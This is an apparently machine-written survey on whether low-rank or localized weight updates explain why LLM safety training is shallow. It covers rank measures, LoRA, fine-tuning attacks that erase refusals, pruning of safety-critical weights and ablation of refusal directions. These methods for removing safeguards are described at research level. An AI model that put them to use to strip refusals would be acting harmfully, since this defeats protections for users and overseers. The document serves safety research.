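# Low-rank and localized safety updates: cause or symptom of shallow safety

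## Weight updates, adapters and shallow safety

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency. Safety training comes later, during post-training, which also teaches the model to follow instructions. The resulting safety is often shallow, meaning that a small change to the model's weights, internal activations or prompt removes the safe behaviour but leaves the model's abilities intact.

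Researchers have also reported that much of the change safety training makes to a model's weights often lies in a few directions, and that refusal often depends on a small set of neurons, attention heads or layers. On the cause reading, safety is easy to remove because so little of the network carries it. On the symptom reading, refusal is a simple behaviour to specify, and this simplicity produces both the concentrated weight change and the easy removal. Spreading the same refusals over more of the network should make them harder to remove if the cause reading is right, but would change only the measured concentration if the symptom reading is right.

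### From safety training to a weight update

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make some continuations more likely than others. The simplest safety training uses harmful requests paired with refusals. For *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues built a set of roughly 10,000 such pairs, taking the requests from a public collection of toxic prompts and the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Released models usually also go through preference training, which raises the probability of the better of two answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the answer, which *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes to the tendency of a text to continue as it began.

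Most of a model's weights are in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Each layer of the network receives the text so far as lists of numbers and multiplies such a list, x, by a matrix W to get a new list, Wx. Even a small model has many of these matrices. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured 168 of them in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion weights.

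The weight update, ΔW, is the matrix after training minus the same matrix before it, so it depends on which two versions of the model a researcher compares. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtract the weights of a base model, trained only on raw text, from those of the finished assistant. That difference contains everything post-training taught, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so they also compute a second update by training the base model only on safe responses from a safety dataset. Later fine-tuning produces its own ΔW, so any explanation of fragile refusals involves at least two updates, one that added the refusals and one that weakened them. The dispute between the two readings is about the rank of the update that added them.

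### Rank, with a small example

An update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can contain nearly 16.8 million small changes, which are hard to interpret one by one. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of pieces of the form σuvᵀ, where v is an input direction (vᵀ is v written as a row), u is an output direction, and the singular value σ is the strength of the piece. Given an input x, each piece measures how far x points along v, multiplies that by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. The input directions of different pieces are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength.

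Take a matrix of three rows and three columns:

```
 6   6   0         2   4   4         4   2  -4
 6   9   6    =    4   8   8    +    2   1  -2
 0   6  12         4   8   8        -4  -2   4
```

Every row of the first piece is a multiple of (1, 2, 2), and every row of the second is a multiple of (2, 1, −2), so each piece has rank one. Their strengths are 18 and 9. A matrix of this shape could have rank three, but this one has rank two because its third row is twice the difference between the second row and the first.

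Suppose this matrix were a ΔW. It would turn the input (1, 2, 2) into (18, 36, 36), which is 18 times as long, so training would have greatly changed the layer's response to that input. The input (2, −2, 1) is perpendicular to both rows, so ΔW would turn it into (0, 0, 0), and the layer would respond to it exactly as before training. The squares of all nine entries add up to 405, and the stronger piece accounts for 324 of that, or 80%. An update like this one, with much of its size in a few directions, is concentrated.

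Altaf reports that real updates strictly have full rank, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. "Low rank" in this literature therefore usually refers to a less strict measure such as stable rank, which is the sum of the squared sizes of all directions divided by the squared size of the strongest (1.25 in the example).

A behaviour is localized when it depends on a small set of weights, neurons, attention heads or layers. This is different from being concentrated, because a single rank-one component can alter every entry of a matrix, and a change confined to one layer can use every direction in that layer.

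### Adapters

In full-parameter training every weight may change, and nothing limits the rank of the update. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft to make fine-tuning cheaper. It leaves W frozen and trains an add-on, the adapter, which consists of two thin matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is a small number chosen before training. The constant α scales the change. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, one can add the scaled product BA to W and discard the adapter.

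The rank of this update cannot exceed r. A reduces each input to r numbers, and B uses those numbers to mix its r columns, so the change in the output is always a mixture of those columns. Multiplying by α/r makes the change larger or smaller without adding a direction. Training can end with a rank below r, for example if some columns duplicate others.

An adapter trains far fewer numbers than full-parameter training does. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count as r(d + k) for a d by k matrix at rank r, and uses 4,096 as an example dimension. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full-parameter training updates 16,777,216 numbers, while a rank 1 adapter trains 8,192, or one for every 2,048. A rank 16 adapter still trains less than 1% of the full number.

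LoRA rests on Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that the change a model needs to take on a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Their work did not address safety, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) later applied LoRA to refusals in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They found that rank-1 adapters were enough to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests, and took this as a sign that the safety task is "inherently low-rank".

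An adapter's update has low rank because the method imposes it, so the low rank is not a finding. The experiment shows that training can succeed under such a tight cap on rank, but not whether training without the cap would produce an equally concentrated update.

### How easily refusals come off

A fine-tuning attack is further training that weakens a model's safety, whether deliberately or by accident. For example, a company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own documents may weaken the model's safety unintentionally. Researchers usually measure the effect by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. In practice, another language model judges the responses.

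In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of responses that a judge gave the worst grade. That share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples instead raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues inferred that the safety training of the day made "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

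Guo and colleagues repeated the benign case on newer models with much less data. They fine-tuned all parameters on 100 Alpaca examples, then tested for harmful answers and measured general ability with MMLU (broad knowledge), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and ARC-Easy (school science questions).

| | Qwen2.5-7B, before | after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 7.27 | 63.60 | 6.20 | 75.40 |
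| MMLU (%) | 74.25 | 69.69 | 68.64 | 55.01 |
| BoolQ (%) | 85.90 | 85.23 | 83.70 | 75.32 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 81.65 | 74.54 | 82.15 | 70.37 |

The Qwen model fits the description of shallow safety well because it lost most of its refusals but fewer than five points on MMLU. Llama fits it less well because it lost nearly 14 points, so how much ability remains varies by model. Extra safety training beforehand did not help much. Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the Qwen model on their 10,000-example refusal set, which brought its attack success rate down to zero. Training on the same 100 benign examples then raised the rate to 67.5%.

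*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey so far of how benign fine-tuning affects refusal. It covers 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on benign data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusal in all seven models in the main experiment, whereas mathematics problems and medical examination questions mostly did not. Full-parameter training weakened refusal more than adapters did. Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each original model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the request, these classifiers worked as well on all the fine-tuned versions as on the originals. Models that had begun to answer harmful requests therefore still contained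 the information that those requests were harmful, although a classifier cannot show whether the model uses it.

Some of the reported damage to safety may be an artifact of how it is measured. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and saw safety improve in some cases. Training a four-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems lowered its share of harmful answers from 27% to about 8%. After training on multiple-choice questions, the same model tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. An attack success rate therefore means little unless someone has checked that the model still writes sensible answers. Even with that check, the loss of safety is robust, at least for full-parameter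 training on instruction data like Alpaca.

### How the causes might run

Refusal seems simple to specify because a short rule covers it: tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and give the harmful ones a stock reply. Such a rule might need very few directions in the weights. In principle, a single rank-one piece could be enough, with v as the direction that harmful requests share and u as a direction that pushes the answer towards refusal. Nobody expects one such piece to be enough for a more complex ability, such as proving theorems.

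From this starting point the causes may form a chain. Simple specification leads to a low-rank update, and the low rank makes the refusals fragile, because later training has only a few directions to disturb. Guo and colleagues put the second step outright: "safety alignment is fragile because it depends on a low-rank output routing". (The rank they measured belongs to a different matrix from ΔW, one that records how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a refusal.)

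Alternatively, the behaviour's simplicity may separately cause both the low-rank update and the fragility. If a behaviour consists of one distinction and one stock reply, there is only one thing to undo, however many directions training used to install it. Low rank would then be a by-product of simplicity. It would also be a poor warning sign, since *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports comparably low ranks in a model's activations for harmless distinctions such as English versus French. It is also possible that low rank adds to a fragility that simplicity would cause without it.

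The rank-1 result of Xue and Mirzasoleiman cannot distinguish between these accounts, because all of them start with a simple behaviour and a low-rank update. Finding low-rank updates in other fragile models would not help either, since every account predicts them. Only an intervention can separate the accounts. One experiment would vary the rank while holding the behaviour fixed. Two copies of a model would be trained to refuse the same requests equally often, one with a low-rank update and the other with a higher-rank update, and then attacked in the same way. The higher-rank copy should hold out longer if low rank contributes to the fragility, whereas both should fail together if low rank is only a by-product of the simple behaviour. A second experiment would hold the rank fixed and teach a more complex behaviour. This should not make the model more robust if simple behaviour causes fragility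 only through low rank, but it should if low rank is a by-product. If robustness improved in both experiments, both routes would be at work.

Both experiments are hard to run cleanly because other things usually change along with rank. When Guo and colleagues attacked the same Qwen model, the attack success rate after 100 examples was 4.5% with an adapter and 63.6% with full-parameter training. This comparison varied the attack's rank, not the safety update's. The large gap may also not be due to rank alone, because the adapter runs used a learning rate four times as high and larger batches, and trained far fewer parameters. A fair test of the safety update's rank would have to match the two copies on the size of the update, the layers it touches, and how often they refuse before the attack begins.

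## How the rank of an update is measured

Both readings assume that safety training produces a low-rank update, but "rank" in this literature refers to several different calculations. Published measurements of fine-tuning updates that seem to contradict one another can therefore hold for the same matrix. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported that updates from preference training and reinforcement learning have 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reported that a single direction per matrix accounts for nearly all of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning.

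### Five measures of one matrix

All the common measures of rank start from a matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂, …, listed in decreasing order. Researchers call the sum of their squares the matrix's energy. Singular direction i holds a share pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ² of that energy.

Take a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
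| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | about 88 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁², which equals 1/p₁ | about 2.0 |

Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. If the cutoff is 1% of the strongest value, or 0.1, all hundred values exceed it and the threshold count is 100. A cutoff of 11% would give a count of 1, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the cutoff. The total energy, which is the sum of the squared values, is 100 + 99 = 199. The strong direction holds just over half of that, and reaching 90% takes another 80 weak directions, so the energy rank is 81.

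Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, devised the entropy measure for signal processing as a version of rank that varies continuously. The measure treats the singular values as a probability distribution and takes the exponential of its entropy, which is higher the more evenly the values are spread. The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only if all the nonzero singular values are the same. The formula uses the singular values rather than their squares, so the strong direction makes up only 10/109, or 9%, of the total. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, note that both choices are common. With squares, the effective rank of this matrix would be about 20 instead of 88.

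The participation ratio squares the energy shares before adding them, so the weak directions add very little to the sum. The strong direction contributes 0.2525 and the other ninety-nine together contribute 0.0025. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, which is 199/100.

Three of the measures are closely related. Altaf points out that the participation ratio and stable rank belong to one family, the Rényi ranks, and that the threshold count approximates a third member:

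```
R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))
```

This formula counts the nonzero directions at α = 0, gives the participation ratio at α = 2, and approaches stable rank as α grows without limit. For any matrix, R_α never rises as α increases, so a stable rank far below the number of nonzero directions does not indicate that training did anything unusual.

Low rank is also different from sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights effectively unchanged, even though the updates had nearly full rank. For example, a diagonal update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns changes only one weight in every 4,096 but has full rank.

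### Comparison with noise

To interpret a rank, one needs to know what the same measure gives for a matrix without any structure. Altaf therefore compares each measure with its value for a random matrix of the same shape. For stable rank there is a formula. If an m by n matrix contains independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, its energy is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. Its stable rank is therefore close to

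```
mn / (√m + √n)²
```

which for a square matrix is a quarter of the maximum rank. A random 100 by 100 matrix would have a stable rank of about 25, compared with 2.0 for the example above. Changing the variance makes no difference, because the scale cancels. As a check, Altaf subtracted one random initialisation of Qwen2.5-0.5B from another, and the result agreed with the formula to within 0.01 of the maximum rank for every matrix shape in the model.

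Altaf then used full-parameter training to fine-tune the same model on instructions. The table gives each measure as a fraction of the maximum rank, averaged over the model's matrices.

| | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Random matrix | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
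| Distance below noise | 2% | 12% | 25% | 50% | 78% |

By the threshold count, the update is almost indistinguishable from noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than noise's. The choice of measure may therefore explain why earlier work found nothing unusual. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and measured the 90% energy rank of the updates, which is one of the measures that show only a modest gap between an update and noise. Even the earliest update they measured had a 90% energy rank 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. They also found that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gave a similar spectrum (the full list of singular values), and they described full fine-tuning as far from low-rank.

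Altaf's instruction update is concentrated only relative to noise. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, so nearly 96% of the energy lies in other directions. The average stable rank works out at between about 8 and 125, depending on the type of matrix, which is far above the stable rank of 1 for a rank-1 adapter.

A random matrix is also a weak baseline, since the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B already have a stable rank of 0.178, well below that of noise. Altaf found a more troubling case in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where the main released base model is not the parent of the released fine-tuned model. The cosine similarity between their weights is 0.00, compared with at least 0.99 for true parents of instruction-tuned models. Subtracting one of these unrelated models from the other still gave an "update"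 with a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real update and far below the 0.336 of noise.

### Controls without alignment content

If low rank is a mark of alignment training, other kinds of training should produce a different spectrum. Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text, with the same optimizer settings and number of tokens. One dataset was 10,000 instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The others were Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words of each article shuffled.

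| Stable rank as a fraction of the maximum | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Random matrix | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen the first three values are nearly the same. On SmolLM2 they differ by much more than repeat runs do (at most 0.0003), but the value for instructions is between those for Wikipedia and code. The code runs took fewer than half as many optimizer steps as the instruction runs, because code files are long. Matching the number of steps instead of the number of tokens made the code updates less concentrated (0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2), and the instruction updates still did not stand out.

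The data had a larger effect on which directions an update used. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. On SmolLM2, two instruction runs with different seeds and data samples scored 0.51, an instruction run and a Wikipedia run scored 0.13, and random directions would score 0.02. Two updates can therefore have similar stable ranks even when their strongest directions overlap little.

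The scrambled articles gave the most concentrated update on both models, which shows that a model can acquire a very concentrated update without learning anything useful. One possible reason is that simple lessons produce low-rank updates, since scrambled articles teach little beyond how often each word occurs. Altaf tested whether the strongest directions push the model towards frequent words, but the instruction and code updates showed the same tendency, so the result remains unexplained.

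In a second control, Altaf used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers, then trained another copy on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half. The swaps left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the normally trained model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the model trained on swapped data 51%, which is no better than chance. The two updates were the same size and had almost the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055.

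The preferences did affect the direction of the update. A repeat of the normal run had a cosine similarity of 0.084 with the first normal run and 0.001 with the swapped run. The repeat shared 16% of its pairs with each of the other two runs. Altaf cautions that there was only one swapped run, on one model.

These controls weaken any argument that a concentrated update shows something special about alignment. They provide less evidence about safety training itself, because no run taught a model only to refuse. Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, and the preference data concerned the general quality of answers. A pure refusal update could still be more concentrated than its controls. The models were also small, with at most half a billion weights, and each run saw only about two million tokens per pass over the data.

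### Released models and rounding

Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion weights. Seven pairs compare a base model with its finished assistant, three cover the successive post-training stages of OLMo 2, and three compare a base model with a version specialised in code or mathematics. The last column gives the share of an update's directions that are stronger than rounding alone could produce.

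| Update | Stable rank | Random matrix | Above rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M assistant | 0.086 | 0.354 | 96% |
| SmolLM2-360M assistant | 0.039 | 0.356 | 95% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B assistant | 0.075 | 0.336 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B assistant | 0.280 | 0.434 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B assistant | 0.051 | 0.432 | 78% |
| Qwen3-0.6B assistant | 0.124 | 0.342 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B assistant | 0.082 | 0.373 | 97% |
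| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.080 | 0.336 | not computed |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.012 | 0.336 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.013 | 0.336 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.194 | 0.434 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.191 | 0.432 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.200 | 0.432 | 100% |

Every update has a stable rank 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise, although all of them have 91% to 99% of the maximum rank by the threshold count. The assistants' updates are not consistently more or less concentrated than the specialists'. At 0.5 billion weights, the Qwen2.5 assistant's update is less concentrated than the code specialist's, but at 1.5 billion it is more concentrated than either specialist's. The pairs differ in many ways, including the amount of training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the matched runs.

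Rounding makes the two lowest values, for the later OLMo stages, unreliable as evidence that preference training and reinforcement learning are low-rank. Developers usually store released weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, so rounding can erase a small change. The two OLMo stages changed the weights by less than half a percent of their size, and 39% and 52% of the entries in their updates are exactly zero. Altaf concludes that these stable ranks reflect a few real directions on top of rounding error, and draws no conclusion about preference training from them.

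Rounding can distort new experiments too. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bfloat16 during training, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and the apparent update was an artifact of rounding. Rounding can also make an update look sparser than it is, which may have affected the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues reported, since all their models used bfloat16.

### Does an unchanged rank mean superficial training?

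Some researchers measure the rank of the whole weight matrix W before and after training, instead of the rank of ΔW. Wu and colleagues did this with the entropy effective rank for seven Llama and Qwen models and found almost no change. One matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, meaning it mostly draws on what the model had already learned from raw text.

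Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%, and then added a random update of the same size to the base model. The random update changed the effective rank by 0.50%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to 4.1%. The post-trained assistant scored 64.5%. Effective rank can therefore stay nearly unchanged whether an update improves the model or severely damages it.

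This is mostly because the updates are small. Across the seven pairs of base models and assistants, they were only 1% to 13% as large as the weights. Adding an update ΔW to the weights W cannot shift any singular value of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so the largest singular values of W, which are far larger than that, barely change. Real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones. This suggests that real updates have some structure, but the structure is visible only when they are compared with random ones.

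Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method keeps the strongest directions of ΔW, with the number set by its effective rank, and shrinks the rest. They reported that average scores improved for all seven models, and that Qwen3-0.6B rose from 23.7% to 28.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Altaf used a different test setup and found changes of under one point on GPQA-Diamond, with a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, and no clear change on GSM8K.

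The effective rank of that model's update is so high that the method shrinks only the directions holding the last 1.1% of its energy. Shrinking the whole update uniformly by about a quarter raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points. The effective rank therefore did not identify a part of the update that matters more than the rest.

### The rank of a change in activations

An update with nearly full rank can still shift a model's activations in only a few directions on harmful requests, because these requests have much in common. Yuki Nakamura measured this shift in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, using the base and finished versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Nakamura gave both versions of each model 200 harmful requests, subtracted the base model's activations from the finished model's, and collected the 200 differences in a matrix. The rank of the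 shift is the number of directions needed to hold 95% of the matrix's energy, averaged over layers.

A finished model normally receives a request inside a chat template, which is formatting that marks who is speaking, while a base model receives plain text. If each model receives its usual input, the difference between them includes the effect of the formatting. Using the same template for both removed this effect and substantially lowered the measured rank.

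| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation of rank by the template | 3.9 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Corrected rank | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Corrected rank without the average shift | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Refusal rate | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Refusal rate without the 3 strongest directions | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| Refusal rate without 3 random directions | 94% | 99% | 95% |

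A rank of 12 to 17 is low for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and it is also well below 200, the highest rank that 200 requests can give. The rank is low mostly because the harmful requests share a single shift. After Nakamura subtracted this average shift, 95% of the remaining energy was spread over 76 to 80 directions.

Much of the shared shift also occurs on harmless requests, so it is not specific to safety. The refusal direction is the average difference between a finished model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The strongest direction in the matrix had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, but subtracting the average shift on harmless requests raised this to between 0.50 and 0.86. Matching the template corrects the rank, but this subtraction is also needed to find the direction specific to safety.

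For comparison, Nakamura measured two harmless distinctions on Llama and Gemma: English versus French, and questions versus statements. These had a rank of roughly 31 to 37 directions, 1.9 to 2.7 times that of the safety shift. The safety shift is somewhat more concentrated, but all three occupy about 1% of the available dimensions or less.

Removing directions from the activations shows whether refusals depend on them. Removing the three strongest directions reduced refusals in all three models, while removing three random ones had little effect. The reduction ranged from a complete loss of refusals in Gemma to a modest drop in Llama. The test counted refusals on 100 new requests and did not check whether the models kept their other abilities.

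A direction's strength did not reliably predict how much it affected refusal. In Llama, removing only the first direction lowered the refusal rate from 97% to 84%, but removing only the second resulted in a rate of 99%. Removing more directions did not always have a larger effect. The refusal rate was 80% without the top three directions, 92% without the top five and 10% without the top twenty.

### What a rank number can show about safety

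Biderman and colleagues note that it may take more directions to reconstruct an update than to perform the task it was meant for, so an update's rank may not show how many directions the task needs. Cai and colleagues tested this by keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix's update and scaling it up to the size of the whole update. Models trained with reinforcement learning still reached, on average, about 99% of their full accuracy on reasoning problems. Models that had learned from worked examples or from another model's outputs needed many more directions. In these experiments, which did not measure refusals, the number of directions needed therefore depended on the training method.

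None of the five measures depends on the size of an update either. Doubling every entry of ΔW leaves them all unchanged, but a larger update might take more training to undo, so two safety updates with the same stable rank could differ in how long they withstand a fine-tuning attack.

A low rank is most informative about attacks that remove directions from a model's activations, because it limits how many directions an attacker has to find. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured a stable rank of about 1 to 3 for refusal activations in a small OLMo 2 model. Removing a single direction weakened refusal less when the stable rank was higher. Nakamura excludes fine-tuning attacks and jailbreak prompts from the argument, and found in a small test network that a higher measured rank did not always make the trained behaviour harder to remove.

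To show that low rank is specific to safety training, a researcher would need to train separate copies of one model on refusals and on equally simple harmless responses, match the size of the updates, and compare both with noise. If the two updates were equally concentrated but the refusals were easier to remove, concentration could not explain the difference.

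## Where safety behaviour sits in a model

The rank of an update does not show which weights the update changes. Two small matrices illustrate the difference:

```
 1  1  1  1         1  0  0  0
 1  1  1  1         0  1  0  0
 1  1  1  1         0  0  0  0
 1  1  1  1         0  0  0  0
```

Used as updates, the matrix on the left would change all 16 weights but has rank one, while the matrix on the right would change only two weights but has rank two. Evidence that refusal is localized is therefore not evidence that the update behind it is low-rank, and vice versa.

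### Necessary, sufficient and exclusive

A component of a model, such as a neuron, a layer or a direction in the activations, is necessary for refusals if the model stops refusing without it. It is sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. It is exclusive if the model uses it for nothing else.

Researchers test whether a component is necessary for safety behaviour by removing it, but the result can be misleading. A model's first layer is necessary for refusals only because the model cannot write sensible text without it. Conversely, if two components do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing.

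Shallow safety leaves a model's other abilities intact, so a component can explain it only if it is necessary for safety and used for little else. Tests of sufficiency are more useful for finding where training put the refusals.

### Safety-critical weights in Llama 2

The claim that safety occupies a small part of a model's weights goes back largely to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, using one set of harmful requests with refusals and one set of everyday instructions with answers. For each weight, they estimated how much less accurately the model would predict each set of responses if that weight were zero. Every weight thus had one score for safety and one for general ability. Wei and colleagues took the weights with the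 highest safety scores and discarded those that also scored highly for general ability. (They call these single weights "neurons", a word that usually means a unit with many weights.)

They treated ranks similarly. For each weight matrix, they found the output directions that mattered most when the model refused (the safety directions) and when it gave ordinary answers (the ability directions). They then removed only the part of the safety directions at right angles to the ability directions.

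In the 7B model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% under normal use and two kinds of attack. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in a matrix, or about 2.5%, also greatly weakened refusals. With one choice of ranks, the model answered 71% of harmful requests under normal use, while its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed at 58%.

The loss of ability was larger in some other runs. Wei and colleagues counted a model as still useful if its average accuracy on these six tests stayed above 50%. Random guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four. A model at 50% has therefore lost about 40% of its original margin over random guessing.

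The result depended on separating safety from ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those shared with general ability, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing the single most important safety rank lowered it to 38%. Both results are close to guessing, so the components that mattered most for refusals also supported other abilities. The 3% figure excludes the shared weights, so it does not measure everything the model uses to refuse, such as its ability to understand the request.

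These figures also describe parts of the finished weights, not the training update. In the paper, ΔW denotes the part that the method removes. Wei and colleagues did not subtract a base model's weights from the finished ones, so safety training may have barely changed the weights they identified and may have changed many others. Their 2.5% figure therefore does not measure the update's rank. Freezing the safety-critical weights did little to stop fine-tuning attacks, and Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a distinct safety subspace in updates but did not find one.

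Information about harm was much more widespread than the safety-critical weights. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For more than half the heads, the classifier told harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of safety, removing the heads with the best classifiers damaged general ability more than removing the safety-critical weights did.

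### A single refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the model's activations instead of its weights. As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it, first from its attention heads and then from an MLP, a block that processes each token separately.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and token position they examined, they calculated the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each difference was a candidate refusal direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate examples.

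Removing this direction from the residual stream at every layer made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The direction also seems to affect little besides refusal. In the largest model of each of the five families, removing it changed MMLU accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

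The evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal is weaker in some models than in others. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B answered 62.9% of harmful requests in one benchmark, but only 4.4% when the conversation began with the model's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B answered at least 74% either way. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an "existence proof" and caution that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

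### Several directions

More than one direction can control refusal in a model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and found cones of them. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. Every model tested had a refusal cone with up to five dimensions, although the worst directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

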